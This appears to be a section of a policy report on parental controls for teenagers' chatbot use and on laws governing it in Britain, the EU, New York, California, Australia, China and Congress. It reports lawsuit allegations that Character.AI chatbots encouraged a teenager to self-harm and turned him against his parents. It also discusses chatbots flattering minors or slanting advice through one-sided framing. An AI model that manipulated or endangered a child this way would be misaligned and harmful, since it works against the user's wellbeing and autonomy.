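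That study didn't test ChatGPT's alerts, but it helps show how each step reduces the number of teenagers protected. Suppose a quarter of the teenagers in danger have linked accounts and a company's system catches two-thirds of the dangerous conversations. Parents would then hear about at most one in six teenagers in danger, and fewer if reviewers wrongly dismissed some cases.

According to the review, early research on online safety emphasised parental controls and monitoring. Later work argued that restrictive approaches damage young people's autonomy and trust, and that teenagers should take an active part in managing their own safety. Saha and colleagues report this as background to their review and didn't test it. They did find enough concerns about control, agency and power to add a category to the standard list of risks they used, which didn't cover these concerns adequately. The review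 also lists warnings from youth-safety professionals about automated monitoring, under concerns that AI could displace human communication.

All 100 studies came from conferences and journals on computing and its social effects, so the review would have missed most psychological research on families. It doesn't estimate how much trust a monitored teenager loses or show whether she stops asking for help. This gap matters because many of the students in the University of Ottawa's survey who talked to a chatbot about their feelings were seriously distressed. If monitoring stopped such students from asking for help, it could do more harm than good, unless they talked to a person instead.

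### The case for parental authority

*Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that parents should have the final say over how their children use AI. Its main example is a lawsuit by a Texas mother over her autistic son, J.F. According to the paper, his parents had banned social media and set his phone to block apps rated above 12+. The App Store rated Character.AI 12+, so he could download it at 15. The family alleges that its chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents. His parents noticed that he had stopped talking and was losing weight, but months passed before they found out about the chatbots.

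Parents are responsible for the child and may be looking for a danger that the company can see and they can't, yet the company may do nothing. The America First Policy Institute cites the Raine family's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's system flagged more than 300 of their son's messages and that no one alerted his parents. Parents also know things a company doesn't, such as whether a child has stopped eating dinner, so they may be the only people who can connect a worrying conversation with what is happening at home.

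The paper proposes requiring companies to create a custodial account, linked to a parent by default, for every minor who uses a large consumer AI service. Parents could choose weekly summaries or real-time alerts, and set the content filters. One family might allow questions about sex education, while another might restrict the chatbot to mathematics. The company would also alert parents to words such as "suicide", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder".

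The argument for telling parents about serious danger is strong, but the argument for the rest of the proposal is weaker. A teenager who wrote about *Macbeth* and then about exam nerves would set off two of these alerts in one evening of homework. Parents who got such messages every week would probably stop reading them and might miss a serious one. The pharmacists would also learn from weekly summaries that their daughter was asking about leaving science, which puts her in no danger.

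Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objects that Meta's topic lists make parents responsible for safety when the platform should be, according to Android Central. J.F.'s parents had done most of what anyone could ask of them. A company that builds a safer chatbot protects every child who uses it, including those whose parents never use parental controls.

### When the parent is the danger

For some children, the parent who receives the alert is the reason they need help. A girl whose father hits her may ask a chatbot whether this counts as abuse. If he can read the question, asking it puts her in more danger. A boy who thinks he is gay may face the same problem if his family would throw him out. These children may be a minority, but a rule that links every minor to a parent includes them, and the America First Policy Institute's paper makes no exception for them.

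Adam's Law makes an exception when notifying a parent of an imminent threat would risk serious harm to the child. The duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm has no such exception, although the same parent may be dangerous. OpenAI's guidance on alerts doesn't list one either. Any exception would be hard to apply, because the company knows the parent mostly through what the child types. "My dad will kill me" usually means that he will be angry, and reviewers have to recognise the rare case when he might really hurt the child. If they are unsure, a helpline is safer than a message to the father, as long as somebody answers it.

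Privacy also matters in families where nobody is in danger. The gamer may want to find out what she thinks about pharmacy before she tells her father, just as he might talk to a friend before telling his wife that he wants to sell the shop. If he can see each doubt as she types it, she may have to defend it before she knows whether she believes it. She may also start to ask only questions she wouldn't mind him seeing. Her parents would then find her conversations reassuring but know less about her than if they had never looked.

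But privacy can also harm children. Mathias Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT never alerted them to the danger he was in. A teenager who is getting worse may not recognise it, and the chatbot may be part of the problem. That is a good reason to alert his parents when his life is at risk, but not to let them read what he asks about Marcus Aurelius. The UN committee on children's rights took a similar view when it warned about monitoring software.

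### Which controls also direct a child's values

A useful test of a control is whether parents would still want it if their child already shared their values. Suppose the pharmacists' daughter wanted to take over the shop. Her parents would still want to know if she was thinking of harming herself, and they would still want her asleep by midnight, but they would have no use for a weekly list of the careers she had asked about.

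Narrow alerts pass this test because they tell her parents that she is in danger without revealing what she wants to become. An alert for the word "sex" or "religion" is too broad to pass, since it is a way of reading her conversations. Time limits also pass, because a limit of two hours a day applies equally to gaming and chemistry. Turning off memory somewhat reduces the chatbot's influence on her without increasing her parents' influence.

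Blocking can protect a young child but cut an older one off from other views. A nine-year-old loses little if her parents keep Gemini switched off. A 15-year-old whose family also chooses her school, books and friends may lose her only private source of information about other ways to live. California's cut-off at 16 fits the evidence fairly well, since the ability to reason when calm reaches adult levels at roughly that age. A teenager can at least see that Gemini is blocked, so she knows what she has lost.

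The power to see conversations is the easiest to turn into control over a child's values, because parents can use it without changing a setting. Her father can answer each thought about gaming with a story about the shop, perhaps out of love. Meta's approach limits this by withholding the messages from him and showing her the same list he sees, so she can at least work out why he has started talking about careers.

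Custom instructions go further because they let parents use the chatbot to pass on their values. America First Policy Institute suggests a text box where parents could ask the chatbot to stay within a PG-13 film rating, but they could also use it to ask the chatbot to avoid every career except pharmacy. The preference control in the June version of SB 1119 might have worked similarly, so California was probably right to leave it out. Some content filters, such as those on sex education, will always involve values, but a filter that a child can see and that applies to explicit detail still lets her ask what other people believe. The pharmacists don't need a filter on careers to keep their daughter safe, and they can ask her themselves whether she still likes chemistry.

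## What do design codes and chatbot laws require?

An age-appropriate design code sets rules that companies must follow when they build services children are likely to use, whatever a child or her parents want. Parental controls protect a child only if a parent finds and uses them. But if a code requires location tracking to be off by default, tracking starts off even for children whose parents have never heard of the code.

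Some rules let the child or a parent change a setting later, while others fix the setting, so the state decides for the whole family. Adam's Law combines the two approaches, with California setting limits that a linked parent can relax. Few of these rules mention careers or religion, but rules about memory, praise and opinions affect how a chatbot talks about both.

### Britain's Children's Code

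The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, brought the Children's Code into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. Its 15 standards apply to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services meant mainly for adults. The code explains how to comply with data protection law, and the ICO and the courts must take it into account when judging whether a company has broken that law. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

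The first standard makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in design, a phrase from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The ICO's explanation covers the child's need to develop her own views and identity, her parents' role, and the weight her opinions deserve as her capacities evolve. The code doesn't rank these claims, so the gamer and her parents could both quote it. But the ICO thinks a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

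Companies must also give children high-privacy settings by default unless there is a compelling reason not to. Location tracking and profiling (using someone's data to predict her interests or behaviour) are normally off. A child can usually change a setting after reading an explanation suited to her age, but the company may not nudge her into weakening her privacy. If the service lets her parents monitor her, it must show her an obvious sign when they are doing so.

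To help companies judge what children understand, the code describes five age bands: up to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. A company that doesn't want to find out its users' ages can apply the standards to everyone.

The code predates ChatGPT but applies to chatbots that handle children's data. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks that My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, posed to users aged 13 to 17, and issued a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO closed the case in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment.

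Because the code regulates data, it can apply to a chatbot that stores the gamer's complaint about her father and uses it months later. It offers her much less protection if the chatbot pushes her towards pharmacy using only what she typed a minute ago.

### The EU's guidelines for platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

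The guidelines recommend making accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications. They also recommend that platforms choose what to show a minor based more on what she says she wants than on what she clicks on. This resembles Edelman and colleagues' distinction between people's values and their impulses. After a row with her father, the gamer might click on every video about quitting school but still tell the platform she would rather see tournament analysis.

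A platform shouldn't turn on its built-in chatbots automatically or push minors to use them, and it should warn minors that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person. The Commission treats parental controls as a way to supplement safe design, not replace it.

This part of the Act covers services that spread users' content to the public, but exempts small companies. Meta's assistant inside Instagram is clearly covered, but an assistant that answers one person in private may not be. A 14-year-old could therefore have these protections in one app but not in another that gives her the same advice.

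### New York's list of unsafe features

New York regulates what a chatbot may write to a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She described it as ending children's access to chatbots that pretend to be friends, boyfriends and girlfriends. But the law defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out that this definition also covers tools that nobody designed or sold as companions.

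The law lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. Several are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or disordered eating, producing sexually explicit material, or encouraging a child to keep her conversations secret, but restricting others would change an ordinary conversation about careers.

| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | What this could mean for the gamer |
|---|---|
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or act as an authority figure | It can't call itself her friend or her coach |
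| Frame output as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals | It can't write "I think you should keep chemistry" |
| Flatter her or act sycophantically | It can't tell her she was born to compete |
| Raise her emotions beyond a direct response to what she wrote | It can't ask out of the blue whether she feels trapped at home |
| Use personal matters she disclosed over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | It can't bring up in October what she said about her father in March |

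Parents can't waive the restrictions in New York's new chatbot law. But the Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) describes an earlier state law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The chatbot law also applies the same restrictions to a 17-year-old as to a seven-year-old. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't expressly let families sue.

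The limit on memory stops the chatbot from treating last week's conversation as evidence of what the girl wants, which solves part of the problem of circular deference. But it also means the chatbot can't know how long she has wanted to be a gamer without asking her again each time.

### Does banning opinions make a chatbot neutral?

The clause on opinions applies to output "framed as" the chatbot's own view, whether or not the child asked for it. A chatbot breaks the rule if it says "I think you should keep chemistry" but apparently not if it says "Keeping chemistry leaves more careers open", although both push the girl in the same direction. The second sentence may even be more persuasive, because it isn't presented as a judgement she could disagree with.

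A chatbot can also influence her without recommending anything. Whenever she asks about careers, it could list pharmacy first, with three advantages and one drawback, and give gaming one advantage and three drawbacks. Every sentence might be true and none would be an opinion. If her father or the company had arranged this, the clause wouldn't help her find out.

The ban still has some value because it also rules out emotional appeals such as "I'd be so proud if you stayed in science". Removing that warmth probably reduces a chatbot's influence on children. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, warmth affected closeness far more than trust, so a plain chatbot's advice might influence them almost as much.

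The New York law can also make a chatbot less honest. Suppose the girl asks directly whether the chatbot thinks her plan is sensible. If its training inclines it to favour science, it would be most honest to say so and give the reason, perhaps that pupils find it hard to rejoin the course later. She could then ask her school whether that is true. Under the law, the chatbot can still give the reason, but it can't say that it favours science.

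So the ban mostly hides a chatbot's influence on contested questions, though it makes that influence less personal. A more useful rule would require the chatbot to give serious reasons for each option and to answer truthfully if a child asks whether her parents or the company told it to favour one.

### Australia and China

Australia and China regulate companion chatbots for different reasons. In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that cover AI companions from March 2026. The codes are meant to keep harmful material away from children, and companies that break them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A chatbot doesn't breach the codes merely by telling a 14-year-old that it is their best friend.

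China's rules for human-like AI services, adopted in 2026, address the relationship between the user and the AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 covering AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have barred companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. It also called for training data to reflect "core socialist values", so it was not neutral between ways of life.

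| Rules | Who is covered | What is banned or restricted | What parents may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | Harmful uses of children's data; low-privacy defaults without a compelling reason | Depends on the service, which must show the child if they monitor her |
| New York, S9051B | Conversational generative AI, with some business exemptions | Relationship claims, opinions, flattery, long memory, dangerous and sexual output | Nothing |
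| Australia's codes | AI companions, among many other services | Sexual, self-harm and similar material for children | No general power to waive the protections |
| China, December 2025 draft | AI services that imitate people and interact emotionally | Emotional manipulation, encouraging self-harm, designing for dependence | Consent to companionship; block characters; limit hours and spending; see summaries of use |

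The Chinese draft would give the gamer's father the most power. He could refuse consent to a companion, or allow one and read summaries of how his daughter uses it. In New York, he couldn't restore the chatbot's memory even if he and his daughter both wanted it. Neither set of rules gives her more say as she gets older. Under Britain's age bands, companies should expect a 16-year-old to understand more than a 10-year-old.

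### Vague terms and lost tutoring

New York's law does not define "flattery" or "personal opinions". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, says in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a weak player that she is brilliant is flattery, but a company facing $25,000 per violation may also train its chatbot not to tell an improving player that she has improved, even though that is probably just accurate.

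The Business Council, which represents New York employers, opposed an earlier draft. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, it warned that an AI tutor could break the law by writing "I think you did a great job on that answer". It also argued that poorer pupils would lose most if companies withdrew their products, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. Tech:NYC, a trade group, similarly said in The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* that safety shouldn't cut children off from tools that help them learn and prepare for careers.

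Some of the memo's complaints no longer apply, because the enacted law dropped the draft's ban on chatbots using words such as "I" and "me" and its provision letting injured people sue for punitive damages. The objection about tutoring is still relevant. The law exempts chatbots for customer service, business tools, and research or technical assistance, but an exempt chatbot must be unable to discuss anything else unless it is for a business's internal use. A program that only explains fractions might qualify as technical assistance, but a general assistant that helps with fractions and then with an argument at home would not.

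The law's limits on memory are the hardest part for a tutor. A pupil would benefit if the assistant remembered on Thursday that she had confused two formulas on Tuesday. The law bars this only if her mistake counts as a matter "personal to the user", a question the attorney general could settle by regulation. The attorney general can also use that power to add features to the banned list, which the Business Council objected to because companies can't know in advance what they will have to change.

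The Business Council wanted an exemption for educational tools. Under a broad exemption, a company could relabel a companion as a study partner and keep the simulated friendship. A safer rule would let any assistant remember schoolwork but keep the limits on relationships and personal disclosures. This would protect tutoring without depending on what a company calls its product.

Industry groups also argue against any new rules and recommend parental controls instead. In Kansas, a bill to require age checks and parental consent in app stores passed the state senate in 2026 but never got a vote in the full House. HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026) reports that technology lobbyists had spoken with several House members around the time of a hearing in March, though this doesn't show that they caused the bill to fail. When lawmakers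 returned to the subject in November, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told them that families could already set protections "in just a few clicks". Such controls may be easy to set, but they don't help a child whose parents don't know that she uses a chatbot.

### California's design code and free speech

In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on the British code. Before launching a feature, companies would have had to write a report on the risk that it would expose children to harmful content, and then plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023.

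In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies judge lawful content on the state's behalf. The court found the rest of the law harder to assess and sent it back to the judge, who blocked the whole law again in March 2025. California appealed. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so the ICO never had to defend its code on this ground.

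The dispute suggests that a rule about data is easier to defend in the United States than a rule about content. Unlike a requirement to forget a child's disclosures, New York's clause on opinions depends on what the chatbot writes. The state could defend its ban on pretending to be human as a rule against deception, but that defense wouldn't cover the opinions clause, because a chatbot that calls a plan unwise isn't deceiving anyone.

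Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat it as speech at that early stage, and the parties settled before a higher court could decide. Even if a chatbot has no free-speech rights, a 14-year-old reading its answers does. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the argument that the law merely helped parents. He compared it to a law banning children from political rallies without their parents' consent, which would impose the government's authority "subject only to a parental veto".

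### Why Newsom vetoed a stricter law

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in sexual conversation, and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

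Newsom wrote that he supported the bill's aim, but that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban on minors' use of such products. He thought teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping them away from it wouldn't prepare them for a world full of it. On the same day he signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

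Supporters of AB 1064 answered that it banned only dangerous chatbots and that a company could keep its young users by making its product safer. Common Sense Media, which had backed the bill, blamed lobbying by technology companies for the veto.

The wording gave Newsom some reason for concern. Almost any general chatbot is foreseeably capable of agreeing too readily with a child in some conversation, so a cautious company might have excluded children altogether. But his point about learning is much stronger for an assistant that explains chemistry than for a character that professes love, since teenagers can learn to use AI without having an AI girlfriend. Adam's Law, which he signed eleven months later, requires companies to take reasonable measures against such behaviour, which they can do without proving that their chatbot could never fail.

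### The bills in Congress

Both chambers of Congress considered bills to protect minors online in 2026 but enacted none, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). As of December 2026, five bills matter most for chatbots or the wider debate about design.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors | Cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee |
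| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent for teenagers' chatbot accounts | Cleared the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit memory to 30 days by default | Cleared the Senate Commerce Committee |
| KIDS Act | Require policies against certain harms and parental controls, including for chatbots | Passed the House |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Give platforms a duty to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms | Cleared the Senate Commerce Committee |

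The GUARD Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest. It would also require AI companions to tell all users that they aren't human and have no professional credentials, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Blumenthal's office. Companies could face criminal charges for knowingly or recklessly offering minors chatbots that simulate sexual conduct or urge them towards suicide. Blumenthal warned that companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" against the bill. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, civil liberties and privacy groups have also criticized its language as too broad.

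The CHATBOT Act would give parents a great deal of say, unlike a ban on companion chatbots, which gives them none. *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, as saying the bill would put parents "in charge" of how their children use chatbots. Parents could oversee a child's activity through family accounts, and companies would notify them if a child with a linked account seemed suicidal. Parents could also veto far more than companionship, because a 17-year-old whose parents refused consent couldn't open an account even to get help with chemistry.

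The Youth AI Privacy Act takes a middle position on memory, with a 30-day limit that parents could extend by giving verifiable consent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Thirty days would be long enough for a tutor to follow a topic through and for a chatbot to detect that the gamer's enthusiasm had lasted more than a weekend, but also for the chatbot to reinforce that enthusiasm most evenings.

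The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a late change that would let states keep stricter laws, which matters to New York and California. The House and Senate mainly disagree about the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act, which the House left out of its version. The Senate bill's sponsors said they wouldn't accept a law without it. Senator Rand Paul, by contrast, argued that the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful material to avoid liability, and he blocked an attempt to pass it quickly before the November elections, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

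In November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that some senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law will take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.
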